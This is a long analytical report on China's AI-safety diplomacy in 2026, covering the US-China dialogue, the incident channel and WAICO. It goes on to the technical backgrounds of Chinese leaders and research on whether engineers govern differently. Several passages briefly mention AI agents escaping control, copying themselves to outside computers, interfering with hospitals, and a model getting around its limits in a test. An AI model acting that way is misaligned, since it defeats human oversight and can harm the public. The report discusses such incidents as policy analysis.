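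Xi and President Biden made a narrower and more serious statement in November 2024, agreeing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI counts this among its signs that China wants to cooperate, and it does show that Xi was willing to name one decision that no machine should make. But the promise was probably easy to make, since neither government was known to want to hand that decision to a machine, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check. The promise also covers only how leaders choose to use AI, so keeping it would not protect them against an AI system that breaks into a military network by itself.

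China has put more effort into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Before the July 2026 conference, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to establish it. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that the organization could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led framework for cooperation on AI supply chains. Pax Silica's members include Japan, Britain and India.

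An organisation meant mainly to prevent loss of control would need the countries where companies build the most powerful models, above all the United States. Of the founding members that Ng and Chan name, only China has such companies. The others' governments have more reason to want training, computing power and cheap models, which Xi offered in Shanghai. The organisation could still take up safety later. Schaefer, who regards it as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules, won't believe it is making real progress until a broader range of countries joins.

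The CAC published an initiative on governing AI agents at about the same time. Johanna Costigan, now DigiChina's editor-at-large, points out that it has a section on "respecting diverse governance models", which means roughly that each country should choose its own approach. This principle helps to recruit governments that dislike being told what to do, but it would make a common safety limit harder to agree on, since any member could reject the limit as unsuited to local conditions.

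### The dialogue with Washington

Xi's clearest opportunity to act abroad on his warnings is the AI dialogue that he and Trump agreed on in May 2026. The first round took place in the United States in September. It was held under the two countries' trade negotiation arrangements, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade with Washington, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the talks.

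The choice of He means that neither the internet regulator nor the science ministry leads for China. Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so they might treat cooperation on AI safety as a concession to make in return for lower tariffs or better chips. A more innocent explanation is that He and Bessent already had a working relationship and a set of meetings to use.

After Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, the two sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The channel could be useful in a loss-of-control incident. If an agent belonging to a Chinese company escaped and started interfering with American hospitals, Washington could easily mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government and retaliate. A quick message from Beijing might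 prevent that, but Beijing would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. Because honesty would be so difficult, the channel is a better test of China's sincerity than the declarations.

So far, though, China has only agreed to the idea. The United States proposed the notification mechanism, by Bessent's account in the Los Angeles Times. Aalok Mehta, of CSIS, told the newspaper that the mechanism's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. By mid-November, neither government had publicly settled who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

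Beijing has also been careful not to make the talks sound too important. On 28 September a journalist asked whether they were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel. China has the support of many countries at the UN, but only the United States has AI companies comparable to its own, so the bilateral talks matter more for preventing an accident involving the most advanced AI.

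The White House had said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times report, also quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". UDN then gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It is unclear whether that round happened, and no result is public. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which suggests that this question was still open.

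### Trump's versions of Xi's position

Trump's statements are poor evidence of what China wants from these talks. At the White House, Xi called for human control of AI. That same day, Trump wrote that leaving superintelligence alone was "China's position also".

Trump's claim was partly right. Xi has never publicly proposed pausing or limiting training, so the two presidents may well have held similar views on restricting development. But Xi had been asking for new laws, monitoring and emergency systems for more than a year, so he hardly wanted to leave things as they were. The agreement on an incident channel soon afterwards also went beyond doing nothing.

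*Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that by November Trump was claiming Xi shared his wish for "moderate regulations". Xi's public wording had barely changed in those two months, but Trump had become more willing to talk about rules. On both occasions Trump attributed his own current opinion to Xi, so neither remark reveals much about China. VOA reports that in Shenzhen Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which gave Xi little reason to make a commitment that required sacrifices from China.

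Bessent's claim that the presidents agreed to keep humans in military decisions would matter more if Beijing confirmed it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. China would give up some of that advantage if it accepted a strict rule that a person must approve each attack.

But Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Volný also asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation. In the second case, the machines could choose every target while both governments kept their word. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to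 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Each government also tends to see the other's models as the danger. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese models "are dangerous" and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had written about American models in similar terms in September. If both sides bring this view to the dialogue, they will find it easier to talk about hackers than about their own companies losing control of a system.

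### Why China combines warnings with so few limits

MIRI reads Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate on the problem of AI. If China's leaders are truly worried, we would expect them to take precautions that require money or time, including some that foreigners won't notice. The agent guidelines and the emergency plan fit this prediction, but the lack of any known requirement to test for loss of control does not fit it well. Such a requirement would cost little compared with what the government spends on AI and the costs it has imposed on technology companies in the past.

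A wish to lead the developing world explains much of the diplomacy. Chen of The Asia Group thinks Xi's Shanghai speech can be read as signalling that China is a reliable partner for poorer countries, and Schaefer and Costigan describe the new organisation and its accompanying documents in similar terms. This motive would lead Beijing to offer training, free models and a say in decisions, and to avoid limits that would make its technology less attractive, all of which it has done. But a campaign for foreign support can't explain why Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo in January, or why the CAC told Chinese developers to prepare for agents that misbehave.

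China's leaders could also be warning about AI to slow their American rivals. None of the specialists in DigiChina's collection proposes this, and China's behaviour gives it little support. If this were the aim, Beijing would be expected to propose shared limits on training and welcome American calls for restraint. Xi has proposed no such limits. When Anthropic called for slower development in September 2026, Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Global Times doesn't set policy, though, and it may have objected mainly because the call came from Anthropic.

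Lu thinks concern grew as Chinese models approached the frontier. She says officials used to think it was enough to regulate AI's applications, such as chatbots and recommendation systems. If she is right, attention to the models themselves should rise with their abilities, and it has. Xi discussed AI safety more substantially than usual at a national science and technology conference a few days before he spoke in Shanghai, which matters because the conference audience was Chinese. The agent guidelines also arrived as agents were becoming capable enough to need them. Lu leaves open whether action will follow.

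Singer and Sheehan would also expect tighter rules now, but for a different reason. They find that since 2017 the Party has loosened its control over AI when China felt technologically weak and tightened it when China felt strong. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence, but the economy stayed weak, so for the first time one pressure favored tighter control while the other favored looser control. Lu's account and theirs both allow for stricter regulation in the next few years, but the content of the new rules could help distinguish the two accounts. Tests for dangerous abilities would support Lu, while more political filters would look like the old cycle, in which the Party tightens ideological control whenever it can.

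Schaefer made the most specific forecast, writing in July 2026 that Xi's speech would most likely lead "in the immediate future" to more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. She also expected China to keep competing vigorously and supporting open source. By late November China was still doing both, but no new binding rule on testing had become public. Four months is a short time for a regulation, though the CAC can work quickly. In 2023 it published its first draft rules on generative AI five months after ChatGPT appeared and the final rules three months later.

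A mixture of motives best explains China's actions. Concern about AI escaping control seems real enough to produce guidelines, plans and research, but not strong enough to delay a release or keep a model closed. Beijing's hope of leading the developing world probably explains why it advertises the concern abroad and prefers measures that won't put off potential partners. A new rule could quickly change this assessment, particularly if it made a leading company withhold a model it was ready to publish.

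### China's record with accidents

China's leaders could be sincerely worried about AI and still handle an accident badly. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China, according to passages quoted in *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reasons it gives are the Party's haste to develop AI, its mismanagement of past crises and its censorship of information about accidents. Its examples include industrial disasters, COVID-19 and the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth, which ended in famine. The report adds that countries that believe they are slightly behind in a technological race have historically taken the greatest risks. It also cites a 2022 survey in which the Chinese public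 was the most optimistic in the world about AI. Chinese leaders may therefore face less public pressure to be careful than leaders elsewhere.

The forum member who recommended the report called its perspective "relatively hawkish", and its comparisons need some care. A famine caused by false harvest figures is very different from a faulty AI model, but in both cases local interests can delay bad news from reaching Beijing. For example, an engineer in a provincial city might notice a company's agent copying itself to outside computers. Her manager may want to protect a product launch, and the city's officials, who have subsidised the company, may want to protect their AI+ figures, so both have a reason to delay reporting it. However seriously Xi takes the danger, Beijing may not hear about the escape until the copies have spread, and it can't report the accident to Washington through the incident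 channel before then.

The record of AI incidents neither confirms nor refutes the sceptics' view. The most serious known escape of 2026 involved agents from OpenAI, an American company, while K3 got around its limits in a British test. This could mean that Chinese developers have been more careful, or that their most capable systems are weaker. It could also mean that censors have hidden accidents, so the short list of Chinese ones is not reassuring. The sceptics describe a government that hides its failures. China's acceptance of an incident channel is evidence against that, but it is not publicly known to have sent an alert.

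## How many of China's leaders are engineers?

Around the year 2000, most of China's top leaders were engineers. Today roughly a third or fewer have a technical background, depending on how one counts. Three of the seven men on the Standing Committee have a first degree in engineering, but only Ding Xuexiang went on to a technical career. Xi Jinping studied chemical engineering but never worked as an engineer.

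Archive MacroPolo's *The Return of Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2023), a web article, claims that 75 per cent of Politburo members have backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). That figure would have been right in 2002, but MacroPolo's *Nanometers over GDP* (2023) counts only eight such members out of 24. MacroPolo is a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, and Archive MacroPolo is a website with a similar name.

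### How engineers came to run China

Specialists call engineers and scientists who became officials "technocrats". Cheng Li's *Chinese Technocrats 2.0* (2022) limits the term to officials who trained in engineering or natural science, worked in a technical profession and reached a leadership post. This excludes economists, bankers and politicians who studied engineering but went straight into Party work.

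By this definition China had hardly any technocrats in 1982. Li Peng, the minister for electric power and a future premier, was the only technocrat among the State Council's ministers. No provincial Party secretary or governor had a college-level technical education. Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, then pushed to recruit engineers. Their share of the Central Committee, which has about 200 full members and ranks just below the Politburo, rose from 2 per cent in 1982 to almost 20 per cent in 1987 and over half in 1997. By the turn of the century technocrats held 70 per cent of ministries and about three-quarters of the top provincial posts. Every member of the Standing Committees of 1997 and 2002 was an engineer by training.

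Cheng Li and another political scientist, Lynn White, followed this turnover from the 1980s and in 1988 described it as a move "from mobilizers to managers". The sociologist Joel Andreas gave a longer history in *Rise of the Red Engineers* (2009), a study of Tsinghua University in Beijing. He argues that after the 1949 revolution China had two rival elites: Communist veterans, many with little schooling, and educated people from the old upper classes. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 drove them together by attacking both, and after Mao's death they merged into a new ruling class with Party credentials and technical degrees. Tsinghua taught engineering and groomed young Communists at the same time, and Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, graduated from it.

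Andreas argues that engineers rose to power because they were politically reliable as well as technically skilled. Mao's government had also drastically cut back the teaching of law and social science, so ambitious students in the 1950s and early 1960s often ended up in engineering. Many of that generation's engineers might have become lawyers in another country.

### The decline and the partial return

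| Year of Party congress | Technocrats among full members of the Central Committee | Technocrats on the Politburo |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 44.9% | 18 of 24 |
| 2007 | 31.3% | 13 of 25 |
| 2012 | 21.5% | 4 of 25 |
| 2017 | 17.6% | 2 of 25 |
| 2022 | 34% | 8 of 24 |

The figures up to 2017 come from Cheng Li and those for 2022 from MacroPolo, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The decline began before Xi took power in 2012, although the steepest fall on the Politburo came that year.

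Cheng Li attributes much of the decline in engineers to Hu Jintao, who promoted people from the Communist Youth League, his own power base. Most of them had studied economic management, law, the humanities or Party affairs. MacroPolo's *The Return of The Technocrats in Chinese Politics* (2022) also cites a shortage of candidates. Officials born in the 1950s grew up during the Cultural Revolution, and many missed university altogether. Provinces also wanted leaders who could attract investment as China opened to world trade and grew fast.

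The two sources disagree about when the number of technocrats was lowest. Cheng Li's figures for the Central Committee fall until 2017, whereas MacroPolo's are lowest in Hu's second term, from 2007 to 2012, and recover in Xi's second term, which began in 2017. This may be partly because MacroPolo's data come from provincial leaders, and Xi seems to have promoted technocrats in the provinces first. In Xi's second term, technocrats received 17 of the 30 promotions from governor to provincial Party secretary (57 per cent), compared with 14 per cent in Hu's second term.

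MacroPolo and Cheng Li also classify people differently. MacroPolo found 69 technocrats among the 205 full members of the 2022 Central Committee, an increase of 35 per cent. That implies about 51 in 2017, or a quarter of the members, while Li's 17.6 per cent works out at about 36. Both definitions require technical training and technical work, yet some 15 people on the 2017 committee seem to have met MacroPolo's but not Li's. The counts for 2022 differ as well. The Heritage Foundation's *The Life of the Party* cites a figure from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, of 40 per cent with science and technology backgrounds. All these counts rise in 2022, so technocrats did return, though it is uncertain how many.

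The new technocrats also have different backgrounds from the earlier ones. Jiang Zemin, China's leader in the 1990s, was an electrical engineer trained in the Soviet Union, and Hu was a hydraulic engineer. Both rose mainly through local government. The technocrats Xi promoted more often come from aerospace, nuclear power or weapons. According to Cheng Li, almost all have graduate degrees, and many ran large state companies. MacroPolo thinks Xi wants them to secure technologies such as advanced chips that China can't reliably buy abroad.

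Officials from the defence industry rose in rank between 2017 and 2022, although their number on the Central Committee fell slightly. Ding and Tang (2024), in *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China*, count 17 on the 2017 committee, none of whom sat on the Politburo, and 15 on the 2022 committee, including four Politburo members. Elite scientists are more numerous but less powerful. The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top* (2026) reports that the number of academicians, who are lifelong members of China's national academies of science and engineering, rose from 15 on the 2012 committee to 30 on the 2022 committee. Only seven of the 30 were full members with a vote, and none sat on the Politburo.

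### The seven men at the top

CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the 20th Chinese Communist Party Central Committee* (2025) lists the seven members of the Standing Committee in rank order, and this section uses the same order.

| Member | First field of study | Later degree or study | Early career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chemical engineering, Tsinghua | Doctorate in law | Village Party secretary; aide to a military leader; county Party posts |
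| Li Qiang | Agricultural mechanisation, Zhejiang | Master's in business administration | Manual worker; Youth League and civil affairs posts |
| Zhao Leji | Philosophy, Peking University | Study at the Central Party School | Provincial commerce department, Qinghai |
| Wang Huning | French, Shanghai | Master's in law (international politics) | Professor of politics at Fudan University |
| Cai Qi | Political education, Fujian | Doctorate in economics | University and provincial Party offices |
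| Ding Xuexiang | Forging technology, Northeast Heavy Machinery College | Master's in science, from a school of management | Materials research institute, Shanghai |
| Li Xi | Chinese literature, Gansu | Master's in business administration | Provincial propaganda department |

Xi, Li Qiang and Ding are the three engineers among the seven if a first degree is enough. If the highest degree decides, none of them clearly counts, because Xi's is in law, Li Qiang's is in business and Ding's, though called a master's in science, comes from Fudan University's School of Management. If technical work is the test, only Ding counts. Cheng Li reports that he worked at the Shanghai Institute of Materials Research from 1982 to 1999 and holds the professional title of senior engineer. Ding may have spent some of those years on management rather than research, but no other member has a comparable technical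 background.

Xi is the hardest to classify. When he entered Tsinghua in 1975, China had no university entrance examination. Mao had abolished it in 1966, and when universities began admitting students again, they took workers, peasants and soldiers whom villages and workplaces had recommended, partly on political grounds. Xi was then a village Party secretary in Shaanxi, one of the millions of young city people Mao had sent to live in the countryside. Students of this period arrived with very uneven schooling and had to spend part of their time on political study and manual labour. The examination returned only in late 1977, when Xi was halfway through his degree.

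Xi's course was therefore probably less rigorous than Hu Jintao's at Tsinghua before the Cultural Revolution, or Ding's, which began in 1978. This is an inference from how universities worked at the time, and doesn't show how much chemistry Xi learned.

Xi didn't use his engineering degree professionally. In 1979 he became an aide to Geng Biao, a senior military official, and all his later jobs were political. His doctorate, which Tsinghua awarded in 2002, is formally in law, but its subject was Marxist theory and ideological education, and he studied for it while he was a senior official in Fujian. Cheng Li found no technocrats on the 2017 Standing Committee, which included Xi, and noted that some members had engineering degrees but had never practised. Whether Xi counts as an engineer therefore depends on whether the count uses first degrees or later studies and careers.

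### The wider Politburo, and who has fallen

Besides Ding Xuexiang, at least six members of the Politburo chosen in 2022 had technical training and had done some technical or industrial work. The table draws on work by Cheng Li and by Ding and Tang.

| Member | Training | Technical or industrial work | Removed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan Jiajun | Aeronautics and astronautics | Aerospace, 1984–2012 | No |
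| Zhang Guoqing | Military technology | Weapons industry, 1987–2013 | No |
| Liu Guozhong | Design of shell fuses | Weapons industry, 1982–85 | No |
| Li Ganjie | Nuclear reactor engineering | Nuclear safety | No |
| Ma Xingrui | Aeronautics and astronautics | University teaching, then aerospace, 1996–2012 | Expelled from the Party |
| Chen Jining | Environmental engineering | Research in Britain, then Tsinghua | Under investigation |

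Liu's place on this list is debatable. He spent three years in the weapons industry, but the Asia Society says he is not "a typical military-industrial figure", because he went into local politics at 28. A rule requiring, say, ten years of technical work would exclude him. Zhang's 26 years would easily meet that requirement, but he spent many of them as an executive rather than designing weapons. Chatham House, a London think tank, counted five scientists among the Politburo's new members, while the South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping looks to fresh faces to confront new term* found at least six with science and technology backgrounds.

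Even the word "engineer" is ambiguous. The Star calls Li Ganjie a physicist, probably because his department at Tsinghua was called Engineering Physics, though he studied nuclear reactors. News reports usually describe Chen Jining as an environmental scientist, but his doctorate from Imperial College London is in engineering, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026), and he earned it in the civil engineering department. A survey of "engineers" or of "scientists" could correctly include or omit both men.

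Removals and investigations since 2022 have cut the share of Politburo members with technical backgrounds from almost a third to a quarter. CNA's *China investigates Shanghai party chief Chen Jining, Xinhua says* reports that the three members who fell before Chen were the generals He Weidong and Zhang Youxia and the rocket scientist Ma Xingrui. Ma and Chen are both technocrats. Of the 20 members who are neither gone nor under investigation, five have technical backgrounds, counting Ding and Liu.

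Nothing public suggests that Ma or Chen fell because of his training. The Straits Times' *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* reports that investigators accused Ma of large-scale "family corruption", and the authorities have given no details about Chen. But Ma's career may have made him more likely than most to be investigated. Outlook India's *China Ousts Former Politburo Member Ma Xingrui in Fresh Anti-Corruption Crackdown* links his expulsion to a wider investigation of the defence and aerospace sectors, where Xi had found many of his new technocrats.

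The Central Committee has also shrunk. It started with 376 full and alternate members. At its meeting in October 2026, 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, according to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). Kommersant's *На пленуме ЦК КПК из партии исключили 33 высокопоставленных чиновника* (2026), a Russian report citing Reuters and NBC News, says that 33 former senior officials lost their Party membership around the meeting. The 2022 shares of 34 and 40 per cent may therefore now be too high or too low.

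### The officials who handle AI

Among the people with direct responsibility for AI, technical careers are common in the posts that promote technology and rare in those that police it. Ding, at the Party's science and technology commission, is one example. Another is Yin Hejun, the science minister, an electronics specialist who spent much of his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chen Jining, the former Party secretary of Shanghai, which hosts the World AI Conference, had earlier been a researcher, president of Tsinghua and minister of environmental protection.

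The industry ministry, by contrast, has gone from a minister with an aerospace background to a former provincial governor. Ding and Tang record that Jin Zhuanglong, minister from 2022, studied at Beijing's aerospace university and worked in the aerospace industry from 1987 to 2004. He was among those expelled from the Party in October 2026. His successor, Li Lecheng, had been governor of Liaoning.

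The CAC is as much a propaganda agency as a technology one. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, was still in office on 1 December 2026, when the agency reprinted his article in *Qiushi*. His byline there also lists him as a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made his career in provincial Party posts and in the Party commission that oversees the police and courts. Zhuang, Li Lecheng and Chen Yixin are not known for technical work, so a strict definition of a technocrat would probably exclude all three, whatever they studied when they were young. That leaves two technocrats, Yin and Chen Jining, among the five people who ran these four agencies and Shanghai in autumn 2026, and one of the two is now under investigation.

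Two others with large roles in AI policy aren't engineers either. Cai Qi, who chairs the Party's cyberspace commission, studied political education and economics. He Lifeng, who leads the AI talks with Washington, trained as an economist.

### Who trained in computing or AI?

None of the seven Standing Committee members studied AI, and neither did any of the other six Politburo technocrats. Ding studied how to shape hot metal, and the other six specialized in spacecraft, weapons, reactors and pollution. Chen Jining's subject, environmental systems analysis, is perhaps the closest to AI because it relies on mathematical models, but its models of systems such as rivers have little in common with large language models.

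Computing specialists do appear one level down, on the Central Committee, where The Star names two. Huai Jinpeng, the education minister, is a computer scientist and academician who taught for almost three decades at Beijing's aerospace university. Chen Jie, a vice-minister of education, is an AI specialist and an alternate member of the committee. Huai was previously a vice-minister of industry and information technology, but both men now work at the education ministry, which isn't among the main bodies that regulate powerful AI models.

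The Central Committee also lost some knowledge of the field at the 2022 congress. In Ding and Tang's list, two members of the 2017 committee had long careers in electronics or information technology: Wang Zhigang, then the science minister, and Lou Qinjian, a provincial Party secretary. Neither returned in 2022. A committee can therefore gain engineers overall while losing the ones whose work was closest to AI.

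Relevant expertise is easier to find among deputies. In September 2026 the State Council made Yu Xiaohui a vice-minister of industry and information technology, as Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reports. He had led the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry's research institute, which studies AI and helps write technical standards for it. He ranks well below the Politburo but probably knows more about how AI systems work than any of its members.

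## Does technical training change how officials govern?

Officials' past work seems to affect how they govern, but the evidence that an engineering degree does so by itself is weak. Researchers have studied whether politicians' backgrounds affect economic growth, pollution, market reforms and deaths from Covid-19. They have mostly measured politicians' level of education or past jobs, and seldom what subject they studied.

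### Chinese cities and provinces

China looks like a good place to study this question because the Party moves its secretaries and mayors around several hundred cities and publishes their careers. *官员特征、经济禀赋与经济发展* ("Officials' characteristics, economic endowment and economic development") covers city Party secretaries from 2000 to 2010. It measures development by the brightness of each city's lights in satellite images, which officials can't inflate as easily as economic statistics. A city's economic position at the start explained 29 per cent of the differences in development, and the secretary's personal characteristics explained about 13 per cent. The 13 per cent covers education and career together, so we can't tell how much of it, if any, comes from engineering training.

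Ma Xueguang and Jiang Ce (2026), in *“学而优则仕”还是“仕而优则学”？*, studied city secretaries and mayors from 2013 to 2021 and sorted them by how continuous their education had been. Cities gained more under "scholar-type" officials than under "ability-type" ones, but they gained most under "late developers", so early academic success was a poor guide to who would run a city best. The effects were larger in eastern and higher-ranking cities. Officials may be able to achieve more in those cities, or the Party may send its most promising people there.

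Wen Hong and Li Fengshan (2023) pooled 49 studies of how new policies spread among Chinese local governments in *中国情境下的地方领导人特质与政策创新扩散*. Leaders' longer tenure and higher rank were associated with more adoption of new policies, but age and education made no significant difference. The study measured only the level of education, so a doctorate in Marxist theory would count the same as one in nuclear physics, and any difference between the two would not show up in the results.

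Work experience has a clearer link to how officials govern. *干部基层工作经历与区域营商环境建设* (Huang Jinglei, Yan Yang and Yang Zhusong, 2024) examined the Party standing committees of China's 31 provincial-level regions and found no clear link between members' personal traits and how easy it was to do business in the region. But it was easier to do business in regions where committee members had once held junior jobs outside government.

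*Environmentally-Inclined Politicians and Local Environmental Performance* addresses technical expertise more directly, comparing listed companies in Chinese cities whose politicians had worked in environmental jobs with listed companies in other cities. The first group emitted less sulphur dioxide and broke fewer environmental rules. The effect was weaker in a politician's second term and for companies that mattered more to the economy. Companies also opened new polluting subsidiaries in cities without such politicians, so part of the improvement may have been pollution moving to those cities. Expertise seems to have changed what these politicians did, within limits set by economic pressure. But they had gained it in a job, and the study doesn't show that a degree in environmental science would have had the same effect.

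None of these five studies isolates officials with science or engineering degrees, so they can't directly show whether engineers govern differently.

### Why a raw comparison misleads

A study that did isolate the engineers would face another problem. Suppose 50 industrial cities grow at 8 per cent a year and 50 agricultural cities grow at 4 per cent. Suppose also that an engineering degree has no effect on growth, but that the Party tends to send engineers to industrial cities.

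| | Cities run by engineers | Cities run by others |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial, growing at 8% | 40 | 10 |
| Agricultural, growing at 4% | 10 | 40 |
| Average growth | 7.2% | 4.8% |

The engineers' cities grow 2.4 percentage points faster on average only because engineers are more often posted to industrial cities, which grow at 8 per cent whoever runs them. A researcher who ignored the postings would wrongly credit the engineers' training.

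The Party probably matches people to places in this way. MacroPolo counts 36 technocrats on the 2022 Central Committee who were running provinces, up from 20 on the previous committee, and thinks the leadership gave them those provincial posts deliberately. If those provinces later produce more advanced chips, the cause may be the money and orders that came from Beijing with the new leaders.

Selection can also make experts look worse than they are. Hallerberg and Wehner (2013), in *The Technical Competence of Economic Policy-Makers in Developed Democracies*, analysed 1,200 economic policy-makers who served in rich democracies since 1973 and found that governments appointed more technically competent people during financial crises. Someone who simply compared economies under experts and non-experts might therefore wrongly conclude that experts cause crises.

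Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing industrial cities only with each other, but this works only for differences they can measure. They can also follow one city through a series of Party secretaries, which rules out the effects of anything about the city that stays the same. But the Party may have changed the secretary because it had new plans for the city, and this method can't separate the effects of the plans from those of the secretary. According to the study of night lights, the secretaries' real contribution is below 13 per cent if superiors choose them to suit a city's economy.

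A better solution is to find cases in which chance decided who governed or when they left.

### Sudden deaths and close elections

*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011), the best-known study of this kind, used data on more than 1,000 national leaders between 1875 and 2004. It examined growth after natural deaths and terminal illnesses because other departures, such as a resignation during a recession, may themselves result from poor growth. According to a 2011 blog post with the same title, growth fell by 0.713 percentage points after the departure of a leader with a postgraduate education, and by only 0.05 points after the death of a leader without one.

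The difference is large, but education may not be the cause. The timing of these leaders' deaths was random but their level of education was not, and people with doctorates may also be cleverer or better connected. Education also varies with the type of government. Using data on over 1,400 leaders, Besley and Reynal-Querol found in *Do democracies select more educated leaders?* that democracies were about 20 per cent more likely than autocracies to choose highly educated leaders. The growth study also counts a law degree as postgraduate education, so its result supports government by lawyers as much as government by engineers.

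Dreher, Lamla and colleagues (2009) did distinguish between professions in *The impact of political leaders' profession and education on reforms*. They followed more than 500 heads of government in 72 countries from 1970 to 2002 and found that former entrepreneurs were more likely to carry out reforms that freed up markets. In a 2006 working paper, Dreher and colleagues had reported similar results for professional scientists and trained economists. The published article still found an effect for scientists, but the effect of leaders' education depended on the statistical method. This again suggests that a leader's career is more informative than their degree. However, the study has no equivalent of the sudden deaths. Voters who want market reforms may elect a businessman because he promises them, in which case their wishes explain both his victory and the reforms.

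Close elections offer a fairer test. If a candidate wins by a handful of votes, luck has largely decided the result, and the town probably resembles one where a similar candidate narrowly lost. In the conference paper *When Science Strikes Back*, Dos Passos and Cubillos (2023) used close elections to test whether fewer people died in the first year of Covid-19 in Brazilian towns whose mayors had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. To qualify, a mayor needed both a degree and work experience in one of these fields, and medical doctors didn't count.

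The study started with 98 towns where a scientific candidate had come first or second in 2016. Its preferred estimate is that a scientific mayor reduced deaths by 103 and hospital admissions by 376 per 100,000 people between March and November 2020. The study suggests that these mayors adopted more precautions, such as compulsory masks.

This is the most relevant of the statistical studies because it deals with science and engineering and with an unfamiliar danger, but its findings are fragile. The preferred estimate, a saving of 103 deaths per 100,000, depends on only about 35 towns. It is larger than the average death rate in towns with non-scientific mayors, which was 80 per 100,000. That is possible only if the closely contested towns had unusually high death rates under non-scientific mayors. In the raw figures, towns with scientific mayors had more deaths, 95 per 100,000, although the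 difference could easily be chance. Scientific mayors in the full sample also reported slightly fewer precautions, an average of 3.5 out of five compared with 3.7 for the others. The researchers could find the degree subjects of fewer than half the candidates they checked and used a computer model to guess the rest.

Another study of Brazilian mayors, Chauvin and Tricaud's *Gender and Electoral Incentives* (2024), gives a further reason for caution. It used close elections to compare female and male mayors. Early in the pandemic, towns with female mayors had more deaths and were less likely to close non-essential businesses, but later the pattern reversed. Data from only the first few months would have led to the wrong conclusion about how women govern. The differences came entirely from mayors who could run for re-election, so they reflected incentives more than any fixed way of thinking.

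Dos Passos and Cubillos also cite two studies that found no robust effect of a scientific background, one on public sector reform and the other on how legislators vote on scientific issues. Even if their own result is right, it doesn't show why mayors with a scientific background did better. A close election makes the towns comparable but not the candidates, and an engineer who runs for mayor may have been a careful person before her training.

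### Do engineers think differently?

The most famous claim linking engineering to political outlook comes from research on terrorism. In a 2009 article, the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog asked why so many Islamic radicals were engineers. *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the book that grew out of that article (Din 2017), finds that engineers are heavily over-represented among Islamist extremists, making up nearly half of the graduates whose subject the two could identify. It also finds that engineers are absent from left-wing extremist groups, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent.

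Gambetta and Hertog offer two explanations. In much of the Muslim world, ambitious young men took engineering degrees and then couldn't find the careers they had expected, which made them angry. That doesn't explain why engineers avoid the far left, so Gambetta and Hertog also argue that a mindset that seeks order and hierarchy is more common among engineers. Part of this mindset is what psychologists call a "need for closure", a discomfort with ambiguity and a wish for definite answers.

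In a review of *Engineers of Jihad*, Crace (2017) calls the need for closure "rather nebulous" and thinks the book builds too much theory on one correlation. He also complains that it treats religion as mere background. The vagueness matters more here, because a vague trait is easy to find in any group after the fact. If engineers had been common on the far left, someone could have explained that by their wish to redesign society.

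The book is also hard to apply to governments because very few engineers become terrorists. If 50 out of a million engineers did, compared with ten out of a million other graduates, engineers would be five times as likely to turn to terrorism, but 999,950 of them still wouldn't. Government ministers come from that much larger group, and a study of the 50 provides very little evidence about it.

If engineers tend to think differently, either the training changed them or people who already thought that way chose engineering. A review of Gambetta and Hertog's *Engineers of Jihad* in the American Journal of Islam and Society mentions both possibilities. Gambetta and Hertog lean towards the second when they treat engineering as a proxy for individual traits. Testing engineering and history students in their first week at university and again when they graduate could help show which explanation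 is right. If the two groups already differ in the first week, their courses can't have caused that difference.

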